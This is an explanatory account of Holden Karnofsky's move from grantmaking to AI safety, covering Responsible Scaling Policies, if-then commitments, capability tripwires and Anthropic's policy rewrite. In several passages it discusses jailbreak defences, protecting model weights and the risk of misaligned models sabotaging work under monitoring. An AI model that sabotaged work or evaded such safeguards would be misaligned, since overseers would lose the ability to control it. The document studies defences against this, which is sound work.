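# Holden Karnofsky's move from grantmaking to direct work on AI safety

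## The 2023 leave of absence and the reasons he gave

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, two organisations that try to work out where charitable money does the most good, and he ran Open Philanthropy until 2023. He began moving from grantmaking to direct work in February of that year, when he announced a leave of absence to work on AI safety himself. He now works at the AI company Anthropic. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, a short biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, his main task there is designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a published policy that links what its AI models can do to the protections they need.

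GiveWell studies charities, mostly in global health, and recommends a few of them to donors. In 2011 Karnofsky and a colleague, Alexander Berger, started GiveWell Labs within it to look for good uses of money well beyond the usual list of proven charities. GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, which became a separate organisation in 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

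The foundation's business is grantmaking, which means deciding which people and organisations to pay to work on a problem. Berger (2024) explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy recommends grants but does not ultimately control what Moskovitz and Tuna do with their own money, though the couple give its advice close attention. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger put the total for 2022 at over $650 million, up from roughly $400 million the year before. Through 2022, about 30% of the money had gone to what the foundation called longtermist causes, which it chose for their effect on the very long-run future.

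AI safety was one of these. The term covers work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether people misuse them or lose control of them. Karnofsky had long worried in particular about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, in a passage that Berger (2025) called prescient in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. By 2016 Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety work for a year, when few other philanthropists were interested.

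### The announcement

In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 February, Karnofsky (2023) announced that he would go on leave from 8 March. He aimed to be away for around three months but said it might be longer. Berger would run the foundation alone, as he had during Karnofsky's parental leave in 2021.

Karnofsky had several projects in mind and named one, which was to help develop safety standards. These would be documented expectations that AI companies will not build or release a system if systematic testing reveals too much risk. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, was already drafting such standards with others, and some of the companies were interested. He wanted to see whether he could help produce a version that protected people and that the major companies would still sign. The foundation would still employ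 him at the start of the leave. He wrote that he would join or start another organisation if he decided to do this work full-time.

His first reason was that transformative AI might come soon, "possibly even within the decade". He did not think this was more likely than not, only that it was too likely for his comfort. His argument is about how much risk a person should tolerate, so it doesn't need a probability above 50%, just as a homeowner can buy insurance without expecting a fire. It is also quite imprecise, because a 10% chance and a 45% chance both fit what he wrote but would justify rather different amounts of upheaval.

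Karnofsky also thought he might do more good by working on the problem himself than by funding others to do so. He wrote "might" and framed the leave as an exploration, but he did not argue the point. Short timelines make AI safety grants urgent as well as direct work, so they are not enough on their own to favor direct work. One possible further reason is speed. A grant that trains new researchers or starts a new institute takes years to produce results, so if few years are left, work with a quicker result looks better. A commenter raised roughly this point, asking him whether he was switching from a marathon to a sprint and whether his own timelines had shortened.

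Karnofsky replied on 21 March, two weeks into the leave. He said he was not sprinting and didn't expect to work longer hours. He was working less than he had a few years earlier because he had become a father. He attributed the move partly to AI timelines, partly to the opportunities he saw and partly to the stage that Open Philanthropy had reached. This didn't fully answer the second half of the question, because he confirmed that timelines played a part in the decision but not that his estimate had changed. (Moskovitz said in the same comment thread that his own timelines had shortened over the previous five years or so.) The opportunities seem to have been a large part of the reason. In the announcement, Karnofsky described growing excitement about particular things a person could do to reduce AI risk, and gave standards as the example.

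Karnofsky's remaining reason was unrelated to AI. He wrote that he had always wanted to help build several organisations instead of running one indefinitely, and that he thought this suited his talents better. At both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, he had intended from the first day to build an organisation that could run without him, and then leave. He had already done this at GiveWell, which continued under Elie Hassenfeld, and he thought it had gone well. Taken at face value, this means he would have left the chief executive's job at some point whatever happened in AI. AI determined where he went next and probably influenced when he left.

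### A handover five years in the making

Since 2018, only a year after Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation, Karnofsky had been discussing with Berger, Moskovitz and Tuna how it could run without him.

The large visible step came in June 2021, when Karnofsky announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Berger had been promoted to co-CEO. They split the foundation's work, and each reported directly to the board. Karnofsky kept the longtermist side: risks from advanced AI, pandemics, and efforts to get more people working on such problems. Berger took what the foundation called global health and wellbeing, which included GiveWell's recommended charities, scientific research and farm animal welfare. Karnofsky later said this put Berger in charge of more than half of both the staff and the giving.

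The four had discussed and prepared for the 2023 leave for over a year before it became public. Staff heard on 20 January 2023, and everyone else about five weeks later. The preparation therefore began by early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, both in November 2022. The handover was not a reaction to the surge of AI news around the February announcement, though an outsider could easily have thought so. It is harder to say whether the choice of safety standards was equally old. Since 2018 the four had been planning for Berger to take over, but nothing in Karnofsky's account dates the standards idea back that far.

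### Would he have done more good by staying?

Most commenters wished him well. Some asked about his wife's shares in AI companies. Within an hour, a commenter writing as Cinera objected to the decision itself, saying they were "surprised and confused". Cinera expected Karnofsky to contribute much more to AI safety as head of Open Philanthropy than through direct work, given the experience and standing he had built in that role.

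Karnofsky's leave can reasonably seem confusing, because under the 2021 split he ran Open Philanthropy and personally oversaw its AI grants. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an outside tally of grants databases, lists Open Philanthropy as probably the largest funder of AI safety in the world. In that position, he could decide which research groups got the funding to exist.

An argument Berger made for a different purpose also strengthens the objection. FTX's founder had been paying for work on global catastrophic risks through the Future Fund, which Open Philanthropy had expected to give tens of billions of dollars in the long run. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future money for the field fell by more than half. Where it lacks clear data, the foundation assumes that returns to grantmaking are logarithmic. If total spending in a field is S, the total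 good grows like log S, so one more dollar adds an amount of good proportional to 1/S. If S halves, the next dollar does twice as much good. By this reasoning, a dollar for catastrophic risks became more than twice as valuable in November 2022, four months before Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's spending on those risks, went on leave.

Moskovitz answered the objection in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He granted that Karnofsky had "a lot of leverage" as a funder, but said that Karnofsky also had vast knowledge of the problem that he could apply directly, that people like that were in "shockingly short supply", and that the need was urgent. He said he was excited by the change and somewhat relieved. His view deserves some weight because the money Karnofsky would stop directing was largely Moskovitz's.

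Other commenters questioned the idea of direct work behind the objection. catherio pointed out that getting companies and nonprofits to agree on standards is a form of leadership, quite unlike writing papers or code, and expected Karnofsky to be unusually good at it. Another agreed that it would have been very different if he had said he was leaving to learn machine learning and start coding. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking for herself, thought even that could make sense, as groundwork for building a team later. Buck doubted that Karnofsky shared Cinera's view of where his value lay, because Karnofsky had spent much of the previous year or two writing a blog.

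The leadership reply answers the objection that the head of a large funder would become just one more worker, but not the objection that running a large funder is also leadership, with a budget to direct. Moskovitz's reply is better, but the shortage he described affects foundations too. If people who understand the problem are rare, people who understand it and can also judge grants must be rarer still.

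### What happened to the money

Another commenter, Jack Malde, worried that the foundation might give less to longtermist causes with Berger left in charge, because Berger was thought to care more about global health than about the long-run future. Moskovitz thought this oversimplified Berger's views, and he expected the giving to rise. He believed the foundation was underfunding the largest risks even if one gave the far future no special weight. His other reasons were that the Future Fund was gone, AI seemed closer, and Open Philanthropy hadn't used its full budget the year before.

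He was right in the end, but it took a while. There are three sets of yearly figures, and they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants in the public database | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* | about $46M | $63.6M | – | – |
| Technical AI safety research only | Coefficient Giving | – | $46M | $157M | – |
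| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving | – | $168M | $351M | over $1 billion (on track) |

The middle row comes from Berger's annual letter for Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and the bottom row from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants. Fieldbuilding means paying to recruit and train people for the field. The figure of $46 million appears twice by coincidence, for different years and different categories. The outside tally also runs low partly because the public database generally omits money that the foundation directs on behalf of donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Figures can therefore be compared only within a row.

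Grantmaking rose only modestly in the first two years. Early in 2023 the foundation lifted a pause on new commitments for catastrophic risks, but Berger wrote in March 2024 that grantmaking in this area "hasn't increased much yet" and that the expansion so far had been mainly in staff. A year later, he judged the pace of technical AI safety funding in 2024, roughly $50 million, too slow. He blamed difficulty hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. The foundation had been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive.

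The foundation's technical safety giving more than tripled in 2025. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, about as much as in all of 2025. It also approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

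This partly vindicates Cinera. The slow years came just after Karnofsky left, and at least some of the slowness looks like what one would expect when a foundation loses its most senior person on AI. In *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*, Berger announced that Howie Lempel would lead the catastrophic-risk work on an interim basis. That announcement came only in early 2024, most of a year after Karnofsky's leave began. Berger also wrote in the 2025 letter that he had at first doubted the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed, and that year after year he had half expected AI progress to slow down. Karnofsky had no such expectation, and it's easy to imagine him pushing for more money sooner.

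But some causes of the delay existed before he left. The pause on new commitments began while he still ran that side of the foundation, after the foundation's available assets had fallen by about half over 2022. Most of the disappointing technical grants also dated from his time. The donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, were becoming more involved too. After Berger became sole chief executive, they gave their views on some decisions that staff until recently would have made alone, so the job Karnofsky gave up was becoming slightly less powerful.

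The value of his staying in grantmaking also depends on which year's budget is used. Suppose, for illustration, that a very good head of AI grantmaking achieves 10% more with the same money than the next-best person would. On the 2023 budget of $46 million, that is worth under $5 million a year, and a successful set of industry safety standards could plausibly be worth more. On a budget of $1 billion, it is worth $100 million, which standards would be much less likely to exceed. Critics who cite the 2026 budget are describing a bigger job than the one he left, unless they think he would have brought the growth forward by a couple of years. He might have, but nobody can check this.

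The scarcity of people that Moskovitz described has since affected the foundation's own grantmaking. The head of its AI and biosecurity grants wrote in 2026 that staff time, not money, was the main limit on the work. Berger described competing for recruits with AI companies, where safety staff could earn millions of dollars a year and, in some candidates' view, do about as much good as in a grantmaking job. The shortage may well get worse. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expected new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went through with their planned stock market listings. If even a small part of that money goes to AI safety, good grantmakers will be more valuable than they were in 2023.

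### July 2023

Karnofsky's leave lasted twenty weeks. He had decided to work exclusively on AI and did not return as co-CEO. On 27 July, in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced on behalf of the board that Berger would be sole CEO permanently. Emily Oehlsen took over Berger's old role leading global health and wellbeing.

In February, Karnofsky had written that he would join or start another organisation if he went full-time. When he did go full-time in July, he stayed at Open Philanthropy and moved from co-chief executive to Director of AI Strategy. He explained in a footnote that he hadn't reached the point of wanting to join or start something else, and that he thought Open Philanthropy was the best place for him to work on AI safety, "at least for the time being". He didn't say why. He left the foundation about nine months later, in April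 2024.

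## Safety standards from outside the companies, 2023 to 2024

During 2023 Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser to ARC Evals, the part of ARC that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and soon became a separate nonprofit, METR. With METR and Paul Christiano, the researcher who founded ARC, he developed the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and pitched it to AI companies. He later wrote in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that he had kept to private discussions, such as encouraging companies to adopt these policies voluntarily.

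The idea came mainly from others. METR explained it publicly on 26 September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, crediting Christiano with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky and a colleague, Chris Painter, with help on framing and language. Framing mattered more than usual because the policy needed support from people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Anthropic had published the first RSP earlier that month and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it.

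### What a policy commits a company to

An RSP states how capable a model its developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR wanted every policy to cover five things: the abilities that would signal danger, the protections against them, the tests for spotting them early, the company's response if its protections weren't ready, and a way for outsiders to check that the company had followed the policy. By 2024 Karnofsky was using a more general term, "if-then commitment", for a commitment that if a model can do X, the company must have protections Y in place and will delay if it has to.

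METR and Karnofsky both used biological weapons as an example. Few people know how to make them, and very few of those would want to. A model that could coach a novice through the work, as a human expert might by video call, would remove the knowledge barrier for anyone with access to the model. Karnofsky suggested considering a novice with a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, who would have a better than 10% chance of succeeding with the model's help.

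If a company's tests find that its new model can do this, the company must make the model so hard to jailbreak (trick past its safeguards) that a determined user reliably fails to get the help. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. If it can't prevent jailbreaks, it can't release the model, and in METR's version its own staff can't use the model either. If it can't secure the weights, it must lock them down as well as it can and stop developing further models with such abilities until its security is good enough. A company that can prevent jailbreaks and secure the weights can keep selling the model, which may also be very useful for medicine.

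All of this depends on testing whether a model could help a novice make and release a biological weapon. Nobody can run the conclusive experiment, which would give novices a model and some basic equipment and see whether they succeed. Researchers can have volunteers practice on a harmless pathogen instead, but that is slow and expensive, so in 2024 most testers relied on simpler tasks such as answering biology questions. A model that does badly on these tasks is unlikely to be much help with a weapon, but doing well doesn't show that it would be. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by making the protections compulsory once tests suggest that a model is close to having this ability.

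### The goals and the escape clause

Karnofsky set out the project's goals most clearly years later, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay defending Anthropic's revision of its policy. He wanted to put pressure on companies, because a company that has publicly called a protection necessary for safety will be embarrassed to go without it and will work hard to get it in place. He also wanted a testbed for regulation, because governments find it easier to require what large companies already do or have endorsed. The voluntary policies would be a floor if politicians were keen on regulation, and might be the best anyone could get if they weren't. His third goal was shared knowledge of how dangerous AI systems were becoming and what would help. He argued that the pressure and the testbed could work without ironclad promises, and that a voluntary pause was never a core aim.

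METR's text from 2023 mostly supports him, though he had an obvious reason to say this in 2026. METR described RSPs then as practice for later rules. It also offered companies an escape clause, because it worried that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, which could leave the world worse off. A company's RSP could let it keep scaling if it judged the risk from its competitors unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

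It is hard to picture a company making that announcement about its own product. Karnofsky's short version in 2024 was looser: a company "may cease adhering" to its commitments if someone who wasn't adhering to them was close to building more capable models. (He pointed readers to METR for fuller wording.)

The clause was also easy to miss. In the original text, preserved on the Effective Altruism Forum as *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* (2023), adopting an RSP should be "a strong and reliable signal" that a developer will recognize when scaling is too dangerous and react appropriately. A month later, METR softened this to a signal about the developer's likelihood of doing so. Readers therefore had some grounds for believing that companies had promised to stop.

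### The dispute over pausing

METR made its edits on 26 October 2023, during an argument about whether RSPs were getting in the way of something better. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author writing as Gabe thought AI progress should stop immediately and that advocates should say so openly. Leahy and Gabe wrote that many people in AI safety privately agreed but promoted RSPs because a halt seemed infeasible, which they called lying. They thought this also did practical harm, because people kept telling them that they were a minority and that the experts evidently saw an acceptable way to continue. ARC Evals had called RSPs "a pragmatic middle ground", which made a halt sound extreme.

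In *We're Not Ready* (2023), published on 27 October, Karnofsky told people who had been asking that he favored a pause. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making AI generally more capable, on building more of the most useful chips, and on major algorithmic advances. He thought the world might need to spend decades either paused or taking small steps between pauses. He put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10%, a firmer number than he had given in February. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers never intended) somewhere between 10% and 90% if advanced AI came fairly soon on the current path.

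But it wasn't up to him, and he was much less sure about the partial pauses that campaigning might produce. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but not chips or algorithms, and then progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought a US law against training runs larger than the biggest at the time would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if it was poorly enforced and likely to end with the next change of government, but he had little confidence in either judgment.

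RSPs appealed to Karnofsky because people who disagreed with him could support them. Someone who finds AI catastrophe farfetched loses little by promising to pause if a model proves able to coach bioweapon makers, and someone who expects such a model next year would expect the pause then too. Once people agreed that some conditions would justify a pause, they could tighten those conditions. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, went further in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He welcomed campaigns for a pause but thought they lacked a coherent policy, and argued that RSPs supplied one.

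Karnofsky argued that RSPs were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. Christiano also denied that voluntary policies could replace regulation, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). Karnofsky thought the danger of governments deciding that RSPs were enough was fairly small. He expected politicians who wanted strict rules to treat the industry's policies as a minimum. If politicians didn't want strict rules, he thought that including conditional pauses in industry standards would be a real gain.

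The charge of lying doesn't fit Karnofsky after this essay, in which he did nearly what Leahy and Gabe had asked people to do. The charge was already weak because, as a commenter on their post pointed out, a person can want a $20 minimum wage and campaign for $15 without being dishonest about either.

A strategic objection, harder to dismiss, was that RSPs were a compromise only with people who wanted less caution than Karnofsky did. He agreed that he had those people in mind, and said that compromising with them was the most likely way to make progress. But if the best-known people worried about AI all campaign for the compromise, politicians rarely hear from anyone who wants more caution, and the compromise comes to look like the most cautious position a reasonable person could hold. Karnofsky saw part of this problem. He wrote that at least someone should be campaigning for a pause, and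 he worried that people might think he opposed one because he wasn't campaigning for it.

Commenters on *We're Not Ready* also disagreed about how much the public would accept. One cited surveys showing considerable support for a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that this support would extend to a pause on chips, because one long enough to matter would nearly dismantle Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips.

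### Leaving for Carnegie

On 29 April 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute. He remained on the foundation's board. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Berger (2024) credited him with doing more than anyone else to shape the foundation's culture and views.

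Karnofsky left because people could easily think he still did a lot of grantmaking when he no longer did, and staying on as Director of AI Strategy had added to the confusion. A researcher who suspects that Karnofsky will decide on their next grant has a reason to agree with him. He wanted to get away from that power, and he thought the foundation would benefit from less ambiguity about his part in its decisions, especially because he was married to the president of a major AI company.

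Karnofsky chose Carnegie, a foreign-policy institute, because it was well outside his usual network. RSPs needed a broad coalition, and at Carnegie he could work with people who knew international affairs and took AI seriously as a possible security problem. One of them, Matt Sheehan, specialized in China's AI industry. Carnegie's president, Tino Cuéllar, had already argued for taking the largest AI risks seriously. Karnofsky continued to work on which AI abilities would be dangerous, how to notice them early and how to protect against them.

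### The Carnegie papers

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published in September 2024, Karnofsky introduced the framework to readers new to it. Enforcement was the framework's weakest part. Two companies' policies involved the board or the wider staff in important decisions and mentioned plans for outside audits, but no regulator enforced them. He sketched a timetable in which more institutions would publish voluntary commitments over the next year or two. Formal standards and outside audits would follow, and governments could begin to regulate once the practices had proved workable, conceivably after about two years.

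Karnofsky conceded that if-then commitments had several weaknesses. A year or two of learning might make the current tests look ill-conceived, and if very dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be ready to contain them. Voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large profits. No test could entirely rule out a dangerous ability, and the worst risk might be one that nobody had thought of. The commitments also suited sudden catastrophes much better than harms that build up through many small incidents. The best remaining argument for voluntary policies is that they are practice for regulation, so their value depends heavily on whether regulation follows.

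In December, Karnofsky (2024) turned to the "if" in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. A tripwire is an ability that triggers the need for stronger protections. Companies had published lists of tripwires without explaining how they chose them, so he proposed some criteria. The ability should have a plausible route to serious harm, with a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, and it should be one that might arrive fairly soon. The protections should be difficult enough to need preparation, because a company can adopt easy ones right away. Finally, the description should be specific enough to guide a "limit eval", his term for the hardest test that anyone could run within a year or so. If a model passes that test, nobody has a practical way to show that it lacks the ability, and the company should act as though the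 model may well have it.

| A model crosses the tripwire if it can... | Karnofsky's view of the damage | Possible limit eval |
|---|---|---|
| Guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Plausibly trillions of dollars, judging by COVID-19 | Novices attempt equally hard but safe laboratory tasks with its help |
| Raise several mid-level state weapons programs to the standard of top experts | Possibly worse than a natural pandemic | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need the best experts |
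| Raise a mid-level state's hacking to the standard of the top intelligence services | Hard to estimate, with a weaker case than some others | Hackers of that level attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Greatly speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Plausibly tens of billions of dollars a year, also a weaker case | Security researchers see whether it raises their rate of discovery |
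| Make professional persuasion far cheaper for each person persuaded | Hard to quantify, but includes manipulated elections | Persuasion experts try to beat the known cost of changing a vote |
| Do the work of a top company's AI research teams at similar cost, or otherwise greatly speed up AI progress | Speculative and disputed, but with extreme stakes | It attempts tasks from real AI research jobs |

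AI research is on the list because of a feedback loop in which AI models speed up AI development. The top teams probably had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. A model that could replace them might be equivalent to hiring hundreds of thousands more, and the other dangers in the table could then arrive much sooner.

Critics had complained that the companies' policies were vague. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) replied that the realistic alternative was almost no risk management. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of a limited set of known accidents, but AI risk management might take decades to reach that stage. He wanted companies to treat safety policies like software, releasing an early version, finding out what goes wrong and revising it. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revised their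 policies and whether they settled the questions left open. He too was dissatisfied, because companies had published few updates.

This argument has a gap. Software tends to improve with revision partly because unhappy customers can leave. Hardly anything comparable pushes a company to make each new safety policy stricter than the last, and the freedom to revise a policy also lets the company loosen it.

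Governments can't revise so easily, because every change to a law is a new political fight. Karnofsky therefore suggested laws that would require companies to publish risk policies with certain general features, such as outside audits, but let the companies decide the details. Governments could also set up expert institutes with limited powers, or shape which lawsuits people could bring and leave the judgment to courts. In his last Carnegie article, *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (6 January 2025), he told policymakers that AI no longer had the stable, well-understood limitations it used to have.

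### How far the policies spread

In September 2023, METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised to have similar policies by the AI summit in France in February 2025. All this happened before Karnofsky's first Carnegie paper, so any credit he deserves for persuading these companies is mainly for the private work of 2023. AISafety.info's introductory article *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?* notes that later policies went by various names. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon published theirs in 2025.

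Legislation came sooner than his timetable suggested. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act in December, and both require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Companies can also sign a European Union code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its most serious risks are acceptable.

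These rules leave much of the content to the companies, as Karnofsky had suggested in 2024. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that a requirement to have some policy of this kind was a substantial part of the most promising regulation, but that nothing had come close to requiring ambitious, specific protections or a pause. A critic cited the European code against him and had a point, although the code largely lets each company set its own threshold for acceptable risk.

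RSPs appeared when the prospects for strict regulation seemed near their peak. Karnofsky had expected them to help build a consensus for rules strong enough to keep the risks low, but that consensus didn't form. Developers in California now have to follow their own policies but remain largely free to rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with Karnofsky leading the work.

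## At Anthropic: rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy

Karnofsky started advising Anthropic on its policy around the autumn of 2024, while he was still at Carnegie, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. Anthropic did not announce the hire. A month later, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that his title was "member of technical staff" and that he worked under Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. A spokesperson told Mathews and Goldman that he was working on the RSP and other safety planning for highly advanced AI. By then he was pushing for a fundamental rewrite of the policy, which took another year.

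### The policy he inherited

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last edition before the rewrite. It grouped protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights. ASL-2, the baseline, was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from attackers not backed by a state. ASL-4 would also have to protect the weights from states, but Anthropic had left most of its details for a later update.

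A model needed the next level of safeguards once it reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help a person with a science degree make a biological weapon. Anthropic required itself to show that a new model was comfortably below the threshold or else treat the model as having crossed it.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether they were dangerous. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. More than nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. He concluded that he and METR had been wrong in 2023 to imagine that a model would cross a single line early enough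 to prevent serious danger but late enough for a company to persuade the world to act.

### What worked and what didn't

Karnofsky's best evidence for the old policy was resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users ask its Claude models and what the models answer, largely because of pressure from the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Claude's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get the companies that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same checks. Karnofsky thought that without the policy some teams would have prioritized this work and others wouldn't, leaving the defenses weak.

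Karnofsky worked on the policy and wanted it to succeed, so his testimony is not neutral. But he was unsure whether the result justified all the effort, and he acknowledged that weapons made by novices were not the largest danger his readers worried about.

The policy led Anthropic to build up its information security, which Karnofsky welcomed. But much of the effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which make model weights slow to steal because the files are very large. He was less sure that this was the best use of the effort. Staff were also confused about what ASL-3 security required. One interpretation was achievable but not ambitious, and he thought a more ambitious one was out of reach. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger came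 from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft.

He thought the higher levels were doing harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and staff generally took the policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. The research institute RAND has described its strictest security standard as "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought Anthropic could meet its requirements in time only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He didn't think it would be good for Anthropic to do this alone.

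A company that must stop when its model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold. Anthropic may have been right about the model, but outsiders couldn't easily check. The episode is equally consistent with Karnofsky's complaint about incentives and with the suspicion that Anthropic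 would change a threshold that became inconvenient.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Karnofsky led the work and accepted significant responsibility for the change. The biggest difference is that Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's requirement in version 2.2 | What Anthropic plans regardless of others | What it recommends for the industry |
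|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make far more destructive weapons | ASL-4, mostly undefined | ASL-3 protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against states |
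| Sabotage important work, given wide access to sensitive systems | No such category | Describe the risk and the monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that models won't commit such sabotage |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security | Complete a list of research, monitoring and testing projects | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and misaligned models |

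Anthropic justified the split as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others didn't, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay objected that "cautious" describes what a developer does rather than a permanent trait, so a cautious company that races to keep up with an incautious one is no longer cautious.

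Some conditional promises to delay remain. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a later edition with the same structure, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety argument, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong protections that it can't yet match. Anthropic will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either condition applies. Karnofsky thought these provisions did more to signal intentions than to solve the problem.

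The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress, and to produce Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The first report runs to more than ninety pages and includes a chapter on the benefits of Anthropic's own existence as a frontier AI company. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, the report needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to hold the company to its public mission.

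Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. Karnofsky thought the threshold should ideally have been somewhat lower. He said few organisations were ready to do such reviews, and that a later requirement would still push Anthropic to practise now.

### Ambitious but achievable

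Karnofsky's argument for these changes was that a public goal works best when it is hard but possible. The jailbreak goal was both, and staff across the company worked toward it. Anthropic had derived the higher-level goals from what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could achieve them. He thought such goals distorted priorities and encouraged staff to argue about thresholds instead of reducing risk. He wanted as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", because he thought measures that hurt the business for little benefit would discredit safety work inside the company and make other companies less likely to copy it, not because he valued profit for its own sake.

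For the Roadmap, his team asked who would have to be involved in each goal, whether those people thought it was doable, and when the company might regret having promised it. This is a sensible way to plan a project, but it has an obvious weakness as a way to control a dangerous technology, because the protections a competitive company can achieve may fall well short of what is needed. Karnofsky accepted this. He has never believed that RSPs alone could make the risk very low, and he aims for marginal improvements. Someone who thinks such improvements won't prevent a disaster will find the new policy much less appealing than he does.

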